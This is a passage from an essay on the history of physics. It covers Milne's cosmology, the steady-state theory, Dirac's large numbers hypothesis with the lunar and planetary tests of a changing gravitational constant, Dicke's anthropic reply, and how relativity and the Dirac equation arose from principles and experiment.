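*Expanding space, quasars and St. Augustine's fireworks* (2014) cites Walker's finding that describing the whole of kinematic relativity geometrically, not just this one metric, requires a more general kind of geometry than Einstein's. The paper describes Milne's influence on cosmology as very substantial, but notes that hardly anyone has developed the theory since his death.

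### Observations against Milne's universe

In general relativity, a universe that expands as Milne's does must be empty. *An Interpretation of Milne Cosmology* calls this troubling, since the real universe clearly contains matter. *A Curious Explanation of Some Cosmological Phenomena* (2013) replies that Milne did not derive his model from general relativity, so it need not be empty. That reply is fair, so a better test of the model would not assume Einstein's equations.

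Astronomers have such a test in the spacing of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which has grown with the expansion. The smaller the angle this distance covers on the sky, the further away the galaxies are. If we remove the effect of the expansion, Milne's model makes the distance to a galaxy proportional to (1 + z) − 1/(1 + z), where z is its redshift. Matter at redshift 2.33 should then be 3.6 times as far away as matter at redshift 0.51. The DESI survey of galaxies and quasars found a ratio of about 2.9, with an error of about 2 per cent.

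In the 1930s nobody could measure distances at such redshifts. When the Royal Astronomical Society and the Physical Society reviewed cosmology in 1939, McVittie reported that observations still could not distinguish Milne's theory from general relativity.

### The steady-state universe

Hermann Bondi, a young mathematician in Cambridge, admired Milne's method and extended his principle. In 1948, Bondi and his friends Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe has no beginning and never changes on the large scale. Bondi based this steady-state theory on what he called the perfect cosmological principle, that the universe looks the same on average from every place and at every time.

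He argued that if the universe changes, we have no reason to trust that the laws we find in laboratories today held in the past. This is a weak argument, because the arrangement of matter can change while the laws of physics stay the same, as when a pond freezes in winter.

The principle nevertheless had many consequences. If the universe always looks the same, the Hubble constant must never change. Distances then grow exponentially, as e^(Ht), and at today's rate they would double about every 10 billion years. Space must be flat, because the radius of a curved space would grow and observers could use it to tell how much time had passed. New matter must also appear, or the universe would thin out. If space contains an average of one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, each cubic metre needs a new atom about every 5 billion years. This is too slow to detect in a laboratory, but it breaks the law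 of conservation of matter that Kant thought he had proved.

Bondi did not treat any of this as certain. He had learned from the philosopher Karl Popper that a scientific theory should risk being refuted, and he recommended the steady-state theory because it was the easiest to disprove. He said he would give it up if someone showed him "some fossils from an evolving universe".

Radio astronomers could look for such fossils by counting faint sources, whose signals left them long ago. Suppose sources of equal power are spread evenly through a flat, unchanging space. A source ten times fainter is √10 times as far away, so a survey that detects sources ten times fainter covers 10^(3/2), or about 32, times the volume and finds that many times more sources. In a steady-state universe the increase should be less than 32-fold, because the expansion further weakens the signals from distant sources.

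In 1955 Martin Ryle's group in Cambridge reported a huge excess of faint radio sources. Much of it was spurious, because their telescope had blurred neighbouring sources together. Astronomers in Sydney found a far smaller excess. But by 1961 an improved Cambridge survey showed the number of sources rising about 63-fold for each tenfold drop in brightness. Powerful radio sources must therefore have been more common, or brighter, in the past.

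Hoyle continued to dispute what the counts meant, but the microwave radiation that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported in 1965 was harder to explain away. It came from every direction, at a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. A universe that was once hot and dense would have left such radiation behind, but a steady-state universe had no hot past to produce it. Bondi kept his word and abandoned the theory, though Hoyle went on trying to repair it.

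Bondi's theory was wrong, but it was useful because he could not easily adjust it. Eddington could multiply by another power of 137/136, and the Cartesians could change their invisible fluid. The perfect cosmological principle fixed the rate of expansion, the curvature and the density for all time, so astronomers knew what would refute it. The microwave radiation that refuted it also supports Milne's original principle. The radiation's temperature is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000, once astronomers allow for the solar system's motion.

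## Dirac's large numbers and a weakening gravity

Paul Dirac was the third physicist Dingle attacked in 1937. In *The Cosmological Constants*, Dirac (1937) noticed that three enormous pure numbers seem to be related, and inferred that gravity is getting weaker. Observers could refute this theory as cleanly as Bondi's.

Dirac thought Eddington's derivations of the fine-structure constant and the proton-electron mass ratio were probably right in substance. But he doubted that the same approach could explain numbers as large as 10³⁹, and looked for a reason they are so large.

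### Three large numbers

An electron and a proton attract each other both electrically and by gravity. Both forces follow an inverse-square law, so their ratio is the same at every distance. The electric force is stronger by a factor of e²/GmM, which comes to 2.3 × 10³⁹, where e is the size of each particle's charge, G is the gravitational constant, and m and M are the masses of the electron and the proton.

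The second number is the age of the universe, expressed in a unit of time built from atomic constants. Dirac chose e²/mc³, which is 9.4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In the 1930s the universe seemed to be about 2 billion years old, or 6.7 × 10³⁹ of these units. (Dirac's longer paper of 1938, *A new basis for cosmology*, gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake.) The current estimate of 13.8 billion years is 4.6 × 10⁴⁰ units.

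The third is the number of protons in the observable universe, which Eddington had claimed to calculate exactly. Dirac took it to be about 10⁷⁸, and modern estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰. Either way, it is roughly the square of each of the other two numbers.

The match is loose because it depends on the choice of units and particles. Dirac listed six simple atomic units of time, and the longest is about 1.6 million times the shortest. He could also have compared two electrons or two protons, which would have made the force ratio about 1,800 times larger or smaller, respectively. He replied that a few powers of ten hardly matter among numbers near 10³⁹. But if two unrelated numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10⁴⁰ on a logarithmic scale, they would come within three powers of ten of each other about one time in seven.

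### From a coincidence to a rate

The age of the universe keeps growing, so if the force ratio is constant, the two numbers are similar only in our era. Dirac thought it more likely that they are always similar, so that when the universe is 10⁵⁰ units old, the force ratio will also be about 10⁵⁰. He generalised this to the principle that simple relations with coefficients near 1 connect all the very large pure numbers in nature. This principle is now called the large numbers hypothesis.

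If the charges and masses of the particles stay fixed, G must fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe. With t in years, G loses a fraction 1/t of its value each year. That is 5 parts in 10 billion a year for a universe 2 billion years old, and about 7.2 parts in 100 billion a year for one 13.8 billion years old.

In the same year, Milne's theory implied that G *increases* in proportion to t. Two leading theorists had therefore reasoned to opposite conclusions about how gravity changes, and neither had measured any change.

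The hypothesis also implies that the number of protons grows as t². In 1937 Dirac accepted that new protons and neutrons must be appearing, perhaps inside stars. By December he had decided this was too hard to fit into physics. He instead kept the number of particles fixed and deduced that distances between galaxies grow only as the cube root of t. The universe would then be about 700 million years old, younger than the Earth appeared to be from the radioactive dating of rocks, so Dirac suggested that radioactive decay had been faster in the past.

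Dirac even deduced that space is flat, because a closed universe would contain a fixed number of particles and his principle did not allow a very large number that never changes. Dubois, Füzfa and Lambert (2022), in *The large numbers hypothesis in cosmology*, note that he soon abandoned this model. Few physicists had noticed it. Kragh (2015), in *Gravitation and the earth sciences*, counts six citations of the 1938 paper by 1947.

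### Teller's boiling oceans

The physicist Edward Teller tested the hypothesis in 1948 by estimating how hot the Earth would have been when gravity was stronger. Stronger gravity would have compressed the Sun and made it burn faster, and Teller found that its brightness varies as G⁷. The Earth's distance from the Sun would have varied as 1/G, which adds a factor of G² to the sunlight reaching each square metre. The absolute temperature of the Earth's surface varies as the fourth root of the sunlight it receives, so it should vary as G^(9/4).

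The Earth's average temperature today is about 15°C, or 288 kelvins. In a universe 2 billion years old, G would have been 11 per cent larger 200 million years ago, and the average temperature would have been 92°C. 300 million years ago, it would have been above 140°C. Fossils show that animals lived in the sea at both times.

As Kragh reports, Dirk ter Haar objected that Teller had ignored clouds in his argument, which would have reflected much of the extra sunlight. Teller had also relied on an estimate of the universe's age that astronomers later raised. With an age of 13.8 billion years, his formula gives only about 30°C for 300 million years ago.

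Kramarovskii and Chechev (1971), in *Does the Charge of the Electron Vary*, answered that life is much older than that. Bacteria and algae lived about 3 billion years ago, when the formula gives a temperature of about 230°C. They also cited computer calculations that do not depend on the Earth's climate. According to these, if G had fallen as Dirac proposed, the Sun would have used up the hydrogen at its centre and become a red giant by now, at least with the cosmic ages then accepted.

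In 1967 George Gamow tried to preserve the link between the numbers by keeping G constant and letting e² grow in proportion to t. This would also increase the fine-structure constant, which affects the spacing of certain pairs of spectral lines. John Bahcall and Maarten Schmidt measured such pairs in five galaxies whose light had travelled for about 2 billion years. Gamow's proposal required the constant to have been about 0.8 times its present value when the light was emitted, but they found it had been 1.001 ± 0.002 times that value.

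### Timing the planets and the Moon

A more direct test compares orbits with atomic clocks, a comparison that also ruled out Milne's two time scales. If G falls slowly, the size of an orbit grows as 1/G and its period as 1/G². At Dirac's rate, the Earth would move away from the Sun by about 11 metres a year. It would also fall behind the position it would have had under constant gravity, by a distance that grows as the square of the time and reaches about 2.4 kilometres after six years.

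The two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, made such small changes measurable. Engineers sent radio signals to the landers, which sent them back, and the travel time gave the distance to within about ten metres. In 1983 Ronald Hellings and colleagues used these distances to estimate the yearly fractional change in G as (2 ± 4) × 10⁻¹². The rate Dirac predicted was 18 times the error in this estimate. The physicist Freeman Dyson told Web of Stories that the hypothesis had survived for 40 years because nobody had good enough data to confirm or contradict it.

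NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited Mercury from 2011 to 2015, allowed a tighter limit on the change in G of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. It is hard to tighten the limit much further using planets because the Sun is losing mass. *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023) explains that analysts infer the change in G mainly from the product of G and the Sun's mass. Sunlight alone carries away about 7 parts in 10¹⁴ of that mass a year. *Ultra Long-Term Cosmology and Astrophysics* (2022) therefore predicts that longer observations of Mars will measure the Sun's losses, not a change in G.

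The Moon avoids this problem because it orbits the Earth, whose mass hardly changes. Observatories measure its distance by bouncing laser pulses off five reflectors that astronauts and Soviet rovers left there between 1969 and 1973. Biskupek, Müller and Torre (2020), in *Benefit of New High-Precision LLR Data for the Determination of Relativistic Parameters*, analysed 27,485 measurements from 1970 to 2020. The recent measurements match the computed distance to within about 2 centimetres. If gravity had weakened at Dirac's rate, the Moon would have fallen nearly 6 kilometres behind its expected position under constant gravity in those 50 years.

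Tides also push the Moon away, by about 3.8 centimetres a year. They make the Moon's period grow as the 3/2 power of its distance, whereas a weakening gravity would make the period grow as the square of the distance. This difference helps analysts separate the two effects.

| Test | Yearly change in G, as a fraction | Dirac's rate divided by the error or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Viking landers on Mars, 1983 | (2 ± 4) × 10⁻¹² | 18 |
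| MESSENGER at Mercury, 2018 | below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,800 |
| Lunar laser ranging, 2018 | (7.1 ± 7.6) × 10⁻¹⁴ | 950 |
| Lunar laser ranging, 2020 | (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7,500 |

The best lunar bound is therefore about 7,500 times smaller than the rate Dirac's hypothesis requires. His 1938 model implies a rate three times as high, so it conflicts with the bound even more. *NovaMoon* (2026), a proposal for a reference station on the Moon, still cites the 2020 result as the best from the solar system.

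*Probing Variations of Newton's Constant in Strong Gravitational Fields* (2026) puts the change in G at (−1.4 ± 1.6) × 10⁻¹⁷ a year, which looks far more precise than the lunar result. The figure comes from nickel lines in the spectra of white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. These lines respond to the fine-structure constant, and the analysis infers the change in G from a theory that links the two. The lunar result doesn't depend on such a link, but the newer figure is little evidence about gravity if the theory is wrong.

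Physicists know how steady G is much better than they know its value. G is still one of the least accurately measured constants (*Fundamental physical constants*, 2022). Its value is uncertain by about 2 parts in 100,000, but a timing test doesn't need an accurate value because it only compares the same orbit at different dates.

### Dicke's reply

Long before Viking, the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke had found a flaw in Dirac's inference. Dirac had treated the present as a random moment in the history of the universe, but Dicke argued that physicists can exist only during part of that history.

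Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, quotes the limits from a 1958 lecture by Dicke. The early universe contained almost no elements heavier than helium, so stars first had to make the materials for planets and living things, which Dicke assumed took at least a billion years. Life also needs a hot star, and he estimated that the longest-lived stars burn for roughly 10¹⁴ years. Observers should therefore find that the universe's age in Dirac's units is between about 3 × 10³⁹ and 3 × 10⁴⁴.

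Dicke developed the argument in a 1961 letter to *Nature*. To complete it, one has to explain why the lifetimes of stars are similar to the force ratio. A simple calculation for the brightest possible star shows the connection:

1. Light pushes outwards on the star's electrons while gravity pulls its protons inwards. An electron blocks light like a disc of area σ = (8π/3)(e²/mc²)². For a star of mass S, the two forces balance at a brightness of 4πcGSM/σ, and a brighter star would blow itself apart.
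2. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the star's energy content, Sc². At maximum brightness, the fuel therefore lasts for 0.007cσ/(4πGM). The star's mass has cancelled out.
3. Dividing this time by Dirac's unit, e²/mc³, gives about 0.005 × e²/GmM, which is the force ratio times a small number.

The calculation gives a lifetime of about 3 million years, which is roughly right for the heaviest stars. The Sun is much dimmer for its mass and will burn for about 10 billion years, which in Dirac's units is 15 times the force ratio. If gravity were ten times weaker, stars would last roughly ten times longer, and observers would probably live in an older universe. The force ratio and the age of the universe in Dirac's units would again be similar, without any change in G over time.

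The third number then needs no separate explanation, so Dirac had only one coincidence to explain. In general relativity, if space is nearly flat, the mass within the distance light has travelled is roughly c³t/G. Dividing this by the proton's mass, M, gives c³t/(GM) protons, exactly the product of the first two numbers.

Dicke's argument removed the reason for thinking that G changes, but physicists still needed the measurements to show that G is constant. Brandon Carter, who gave the anthropic principle its name, went further than Dicke in *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology*. He had first seen the coincidences presented as evidence for exotic theories such as Dirac's, but he became convinced of the opposite.

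Dirac replied immediately in *Nature*. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Dicke, but preferred his own hypothesis because it allowed habitable planets to exist indefinitely and, in his words, "life need never end" (quoted in Ćirković, *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time*). Carter later called this blatant wishful thinking, a fair criticism, since the appeal of a conclusion is not evidence for it.

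In the 1970s Dirac returned to the creation of matter and considered two versions, one in which new matter appears evenly throughout space and another in which it appears where matter already exists, in proportion to the amount there. Under the second version, a kilogram of rock would gain about 0.14 micrograms a year. A crystal 3 billion years old would have over 60 per cent more atoms than when it formed, and it is hard to see how the extra atoms could have fitted into its regular structure.

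Dirac also found a version that doesn't require the creation of particles. *Time varying gravitational constant G via the entropic force* (2010) quotes his suggestion that the galaxies are slowing down. If we count only the particles in galaxies receding at less than half the speed of light, the number grows as more galaxies slow to below that speed. Dirac repeatedly changed his mind about the particles, but he kept the prediction that G falls as 1/t, which observers could test.

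### The experiments it prompted

Dirac had less reason for his hypothesis than Eddington claimed to have for 137. He had found a rough match between the numbers but had no theory of why they should be linked. But his hypothesis predicted a quantity nobody had measured, the yearly change in G, whereas Eddington's formula only gave the number he was trying to explain. Dirac also had no free parameter he could adjust to make the predicted change smaller.

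Ćirković judges Dirac's approach "rather sterile" compared with Dicke's. It was sterile as an explanation of the large numbers, but it inspired a great deal of experimental work, much of it by Dicke himself. Dicke found the idea of a changing G attractive even though he rejected Dirac's argument for it. Dicke's former student James Peebles describes the results in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016).

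Dicke's group built small silica pendulums, which swung up to 22 times a second in a vacuum, to look for changes in the strength of gravity over the year. If G varied from place to place, large bodies might fall differently from small ones, so the group repeated old tests of whether all materials fall alike. They buried one apparatus under the stands of Princeton's football stadium to keep its temperature steady. Dicke also proposed tracking the Moon precisely, and by 1960 he and two colleagues had named Dirac's hypothesis as a reason to do it.

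With his student Carl Brans, Dicke published a theory in 1961 in which G depends on a field that fills space. Pascual Jordan had developed a similar theory earlier. The Brans-Dicke theory contains a number, ω, that observers have to determine, and in a simple case G falls each year by the fraction H₀/(1 + ω), where H₀ is the Hubble constant. Dicke preferred ω = 6, which implies a fall of about one part in 10¹¹ a year. The lunar measurements rule this out and require ω to be at least in the thousands. They cannot refute the theory, because a large enough ω makes its predictions almost identical to Einstein's.

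Jordan looked for evidence in geology. He argued that weaker gravity had let the Earth expand and pulled the continents apart. In 1962 he wrote that knowledge of the Earth made Dirac's hypothesis "an established fact". Dicke calculated an expansion of only about 0.05 millimetres a year, far too little to separate the continents. By the end of the 1960s he had decided it was too hard to extract fundamental physics from the Earth.

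One of his students, Jason Morgan, had more success there. According to Kragh, Morgan began by comparing earthquake records with changes in the Earth's rotation, looking for signs of a varying G. This work led him into geophysics, and in 1968 he published one of the founding papers of plate tectonics, which explains the movement of the continents without any change in gravity.

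## Relativity and the Dirac equation as theories built on principles

Dirac derived an equation for the electron almost entirely by reasoning, nine years before he proposed that gravity weakens over time. The equation turned out to describe antimatter, which nobody had yet identified. Einstein's two theories of relativity also came from general principles. These three theories are the best evidence that people can discover the laws of physics by pure thought.

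| Theory | Main principles | Observations behind them | New data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity (1905) | The laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers; the speed of light does not depend on its source | Failed searches for the ether; the experiments behind Maxwell's theory | None |
| General relativity (1915) | Gravity and acceleration have the same local effects; total energy and momentum stay the same; Newton's law holds for weak gravity | All bodies fall alike, to about one part in 10⁹; two centuries of planetary astronomy, including an unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit | None |
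| Dirac equation (1928) | Quantum mechanics; special relativity | Atomic spectra; the electron's charge and mass; everything behind special relativity | None |

None of the three needed new data, but only because experimenters had already supplied so much.

### Special relativity and the speed of light

Einstein started from two postulates in 1905: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and light in empty space travels at the same speed c however its source moves. Together they lead to the Lorentz transformation, which Milne later derived again with his light signals.

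The historian of science John Norton, in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity*, says the theory grew out of nineteenth-century electrodynamics. Maxwell's equations allow only one speed for light in empty space, and repeated experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz had already worked out much of the transformation used in relativity to explain these failures. Norton adds that without the odd behaviour of light, any responsible analysis of clocks and signals would have led only to Newton's physics.

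Einstein also considered an emission theory, in which light leaves its source at speed c relative to the source, as a bullet leaves a gun. This theory respects the relativity principle and explains the ether experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley carried out in 1887. But it would allow two light waves with the same colour, brightness and polarisation to travel at different speeds if their sources had moved differently. Physicists had observed no such difference between waves, and Einstein could not build a workable theory that included it.

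He could have assumed less about light. As *The Function of the Second Postulate in Special Relativity* (2014) explains, the relativity principle and the symmetries of space and time already narrow the possible transformations to two kinds, Newton's and one like Lorentz's. They differ in a single constant, k. Two speeds u and v in the same direction combine to give

(u + v)/(1 + kuv).

Speeds simply add if k is zero, but if k is 1/c², speeds below c never add up to more than c. *Simple derivation of the special theory of relativity* (2007) remarks that even Galileo could have got this far, but that the value of c has to come from experiment. *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) adds that only experience can show that this limiting speed is the speed of light.

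Physicists had measured k before Einstein without knowing it. Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is about 1.33. If the water flows at speed v in the same direction, the formula gives the light's speed as c/n + v when k is zero, but about c/n + 0.44v when k is 1/c². Hippolyte Fizeau found in 1851 that flowing water adds only part of its speed to the light's, and in 1886 Michelson and Morley measured the fraction as 0.434 ± 0.02. Solving for k from their measurement gives (1.01 ± 0.04)/c².

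### General relativity and the two kinds of mass

A body's inertial mass determines how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. All bodies fall alike only if the two are equal. Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that the precision of tests of this equality rose from one part in 1,000 with Newton's pendulums to one part in 10⁹ with Loránd Eötvös's experiments.

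In 1907 Einstein tried to fit gravity into special relativity in the most obvious way. In Norton's (2005) reconstruction, *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, this meant that a body moving sideways at speed v would fall more slowly than one at rest, by a factor of 1 − v²/c². A hot gas would therefore fall more slowly than a cold one, because its molecules move faster. Einstein thought this contradicted the equality of inertial and gravitational mass and gave up the attempt.

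No experiment had shown that Einstein was right. The molecules of air at room temperature move at about 500 metres per second, so the effect would be about two parts in a trillion, hundreds of times too small for Eötvös to detect. The evidence suggested Einstein's principle, but he trusted it far beyond the precision anyone had measured. He later recalled that he had no serious doubts that the equality was exact, even before he knew of Eötvös's results.

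Einstein developed the principle of equivalence between gravity and acceleration from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. He also wanted to extend the relativity principle to all motion, including accelerated motion, and to satisfy what he called Mach's principle, that a body's inertia comes from all the other matter in the universe.

These principles were much less reliable than their fame suggests. Norton (2020) points out in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that the finished theory does not satisfy Mach's principle. Einstein tried to make all motion relative by requiring equations that keep their form in any coordinates. Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that this requirement is nearly empty, because a clever enough theorist can write almost any theory that way.

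Norton thinks that a more modest requirement, the conservation of energy and momentum, guided Einstein more. In February 1912 Einstein submitted an equation for unchanging gravitational fields. Within a month he noticed that it implied that a group of masses held together by a rigid frame could set itself in motion with nothing pushing it. He changed the equation to prevent this, even though the principle of equivalence then held only in infinitely small regions.

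### The wrong turn of 1913

By the summer of 1912 Einstein was describing gravity with the metric tensor, a set of ten numbers at each point that give the separation between nearby events. He needed an equation for how matter determines these numbers, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zürich, for help. Grossmann apparently suggested the Ricci tensor, a measure of curvature calculated from the metric. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn (Physics Today, 2015) reproduce a notebook page on which Einstein split the Ricci tensor into two parts and labelled one the "probable gravitation tensor".

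He then rejected it because he misunderstood the role of coordinates. To recover Newton's law for weak gravity, he had to choose coordinates that removed some unwanted terms. Physicists now make such a choice separately for each problem. Einstein treated his choice as a permanent part of the theory, so it had to work for every problem, but it failed for empty space as described by a rotating observer.

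In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, now called the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory, which keep their form only in a limited class of coordinates. Einstein soon found an argument that no acceptable equations could hold in all coordinates, and in 1914 he also thought he had proved that the Entwurf equations were the only possible ones. For about two years, he therefore had arguments that seemed to rule out the correct theory and require an incorrect one.

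The Entwurf theory also failed to account for the unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion. According to the *Introduction to Volume 4* of Einstein's collected papers, he and his friend Michele Besso used the theory to calculate the advance and obtained only 18 seconds. Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept the theory.

Einstein lost confidence in his 1913 Entwurf theory in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that its equations did not work for a rotating observer after all, and in October he found the mistake in his proof that they were unique. He later listed the theory's wrong figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit as another reason for giving it up. He went back to the tensor he had rejected and presented four papers to the Prussian Academy on consecutive Thursdays in November.

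In the paper of 18 November, Einstein calculated that a planet's orbit turns by 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per revolution, where M is the Sun's mass, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 seconds of arc, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so its orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century. Every quantity in the formula had been measured for other purposes, so Einstein could not adjust any of them to fit the result.

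But the equations he used that day were still wrong inside matter. A week earlier he had made them valid in all coordinates by supposing that all matter is electromagnetic, and on 25 November he replaced this guess with an extra term. Einstein could not have found the mistake from Mercury's orbit, because the planet moves through nearly empty space, where both versions of the equations agree. Janssen and Renn explain that the conservation of energy and momentum gave him an independent reason for the extra term.

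### Nordström's rival theory

While Einstein was defending the Entwurf theory, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler one that also rested on principles. It described gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. Norton recounts that in a Vienna lecture in September 1913, Einstein named four requirements for a theory of gravity:

- energy and momentum stay the same in total;
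- inertial and gravitational mass are equal for isolated systems;
- special relativity holds as a limiting case;
- observable laws do not depend on the absolute level of the gravitational potential.

Only Nordström's theory and his own met all four.

Einstein had helped to shape Nordström's theory, and his only objection was that it gives a body slightly less inertia when other masses are near, whereas Mach's principle implies that it should have more. This was a poor reason to reject the theory, since general relativity does not satisfy Mach's principle either.

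In February 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory is also a theory of curved spacetime. Its equation is R = κT, where R is a single number summarising the curvature, T is a single number summarising the energy and stresses of matter, and κ is a constant. They wrote that one could reach it from the constancy of the speed of light by "purely formal considerations". Anyone judging by consistency and simplicity alone at that point should probably have preferred Nordström's theory to Einstein's.

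| Theory | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of light grazing the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Entwurf (1913) | 18 seconds of arc | 0.87 seconds |
| Nordström (1913) | −7 seconds | none |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| Observed | 43 seconds | 1.75 seconds |

Light does not bend in Nordström's theory because gravity stretches space and time by the same factor. A ray covers more distance in proportionally more time, so its path stays straight. The theory also predicts that Mercury's orbit turns slowly backwards.

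Astronomers already had the data on Mercury, but theorists did not yet treat them as a decisive test. In 1914 Nordström calculated that the Earth's orbit should turn backwards by 0.0065 seconds a year, called this very small, and declared his theory to be in the best agreement with experience. Einstein's success with Mercury raised the standard, and the eclipse results of 1919 also counted against Nordström's theory. In 1921 Pauli judged that Nordström had solved his problem in a "logically quite unexceptionable way", but rejected the theory, partly because it contradicted experiment.

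### How nearly the assumptions determine the equations

Mathematicians have since shown how little freedom Einstein had once he had made certain assumptions. The best-known result is a theorem that David Lovelock proved in the early 1970s. Suppose that spacetime has four dimensions, and that one side of the equation describes matter, whose energy and momentum are conserved. Suppose also that the other side depends only on the metric and on its first and second derivatives, meaning how fast it changes from point to point and how fast that rate itself changes. Then, as *Post-Newtonian Gravity in Cosmology* (2017) sets out, the equation must have the form

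G_ab + Λg_ab = (8πG/c⁴) T_ab.

Here g_ab is the metric, G_ab is the Einstein tensor (a particular combination of curvatures), and T_ab describes the energy, momentum and stresses of matter. The theorem leaves two constants free: Newton's G, which physicists measure in the laboratory, and the cosmological constant Λ, which Einstein left out in 1915. Since 1998 astronomers have had good evidence that Λ is not zero, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

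The theorem is the closest physics comes to deriving a law from principles, but most of its assumptions come from experience, including the number of dimensions. In higher dimensions, other equations satisfy the same conditions. According to *The Dynamics of Shape* (2011), the limit to second derivatives is needed if starting positions and velocities are to be enough to calculate what happens next. They are enough in the rest of mechanics, but gravity might have been different.

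*A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (2016) does not need the limit on derivatives and covers every number of dimensions. It instead assumes that the curvature side has the same physical units as energy and stress. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) responds to arguments of this general kind by arguing that theorists can question the assumptions.

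The least secure assumption is that gravity involves only the metric. *Modified theories of Gravity* (2022) lists the absence of extra fields among the conditions of Lovelock's theorem, and Brans-Dicke theory violates this condition by adding a field. The theorem also doesn't apply to Nordström's theory, which has one equation for a single number, because Lovelock assumed a tensor.

Particle physicists reached nearly the same equations from quantum theory. In outline, they argue as follows:

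1. Particles carry forces, and relativity classifies particles by their mass and their spin, a built-in angular momentum. An inverse-square force that acts over very long distances needs a carrier with almost no mass.
2. A carrier of spin 1 makes like charges repel, as in electricity. Gravity makes masses attract, which leaves spin 0 or spin 2. Carriers with higher spin cannot produce long-range forces.
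3. A massless carrier of spin 0 gives a theory like Nordström's, in which light does not bend. Light does bend, so the spin must be 2.
4. A massless carrier of spin 2 leads to contradictions unless it acts on all energy equally, including the energy of gravity itself. Including that energy consistently leads to Einstein's equations.

*Lovelock solutions in the presence of matter sources* (2010) notes that this result is closely related to Lovelock's theorem. The argument even yields the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which Einstein had to assume. But its second and third steps depend on observing that masses attract and that light bends. Physicists also worked out the argument decades after 1915, already knowing which equations they hoped to reach.

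### What Dirac's equation contained

Dirac had two well-tested theories to combine. Special relativity relates a particle's energy E to its momentum p and mass m by E² = p²c² + m²c⁴. Quantum mechanics replaces E with a rate of change in time and p with a rate of change in space. Making these replacements directly in the energy formula gives the Klein-Gordon equation, which several physicists found in 1926. But that equation gives the wrong values for some of hydrogen's energy levels, and it seemed to allow negative probabilities.

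Dirac wanted an equation with E to the first power, so that the electron's present state would be enough to determine its future one. For motion along a line, he needed

E = αpc + βmc².

Squaring this gives the relativistic formula only if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. Ordinary numbers can't meet all three conditions, because the first two require α and β to each be 1 or −1, which makes αβ + βα either 2 or −2. Square arrays of numbers can, because the order in which they are multiplied can change the result. For motion in three dimensions, the smallest arrays that work are 4 × 4, so the electron's wave needs four components.

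The extra components gave the electron exactly the spin that physicists had inferred from atomic spectra, although Dirac had not put spin into the equation. They also gave it the right magnetism, twice what one would expect from a charge circulating with the same angular momentum. When Pauli described both in 1927, he had to add them by hand.

The equation also had solutions with negative energy, which at first looked like a defect. In 1930 Dirac suggested that electrons fill almost all of the negative-energy states, and that an empty one, a "hole", would behave like a particle with positive charge. He took the holes to be protons, the only positive particles then known, which would have reduced all matter to one kind of particle. But a proton is far heavier than an electron, and Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron. J. Robert Oppenheimer also argued that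 if protons were holes, electrons would fall into them and ordinary matter would vanish in a tiny fraction of a second.

Dirac accepted these objections in 1931 and predicted a new particle, the anti-electron. Carl Anderson, who was not trying to test the prediction, found it in cosmic rays the next year, and it became known as the positron. Dirac's reasoning had led to something new, but he misinterpreted it at first because he tried to match it to a particle he already knew.

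Dirac's success with magnetism also depended on an extra assumption. Adding a term to his equation can change the particle's magnetism by any amount without violating relativity or quantum mechanics. Dirac used the simplest version, without the term. Most theorists expected the same version to work for the proton, but in 1933 Otto Stern and his colleagues found that the proton's magnetism was about two and a half times the predicted value.

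The value is not exact even for the electron. In 1947 Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley found that the electron's magnetism is about 0.12 per cent stronger than Dirac's equation implies. Julian Schwinger explained most of the excess by the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field, which adds a fraction α/2π, or 0.00116. Here α is the fine-structure constant, whose value comes from measurement.

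### Einstein's 1933 lecture

Successes like these led Einstein to say, in a lecture at Oxford in June 1933, that he held it true "that pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". He argued in the published text, *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934), that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas, so a theorist can find its laws by looking for the simplest equations.

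In the same lecture Einstein said that "all knowledge of reality starts from experience and ends in it". He called the basic principles of physics free inventions that nobody can justify a priori, and said that physicists must judge their usefulness by experience. This is closer to the hypothetico-deductive method than to Descartes's method, though Einstein was also strongly confident that simplicity would lead theorists to the right hypothesis.

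Einstein's examples give mixed support to his confidence in mathematical simplicity. He said that the simplest laws for a curved spacetime lead to general relativity, but Nordström's single equation for gravity is simpler by most standards. He also described semivectors, mathematical objects he had developed with Walther Mayer, whose simplest equations seemed to explain why there are two charged particles of different mass. Valentine Bargmann soon showed that semivectors are only combinations of the quantities already in Dirac's equation, and physicists stopped using them.

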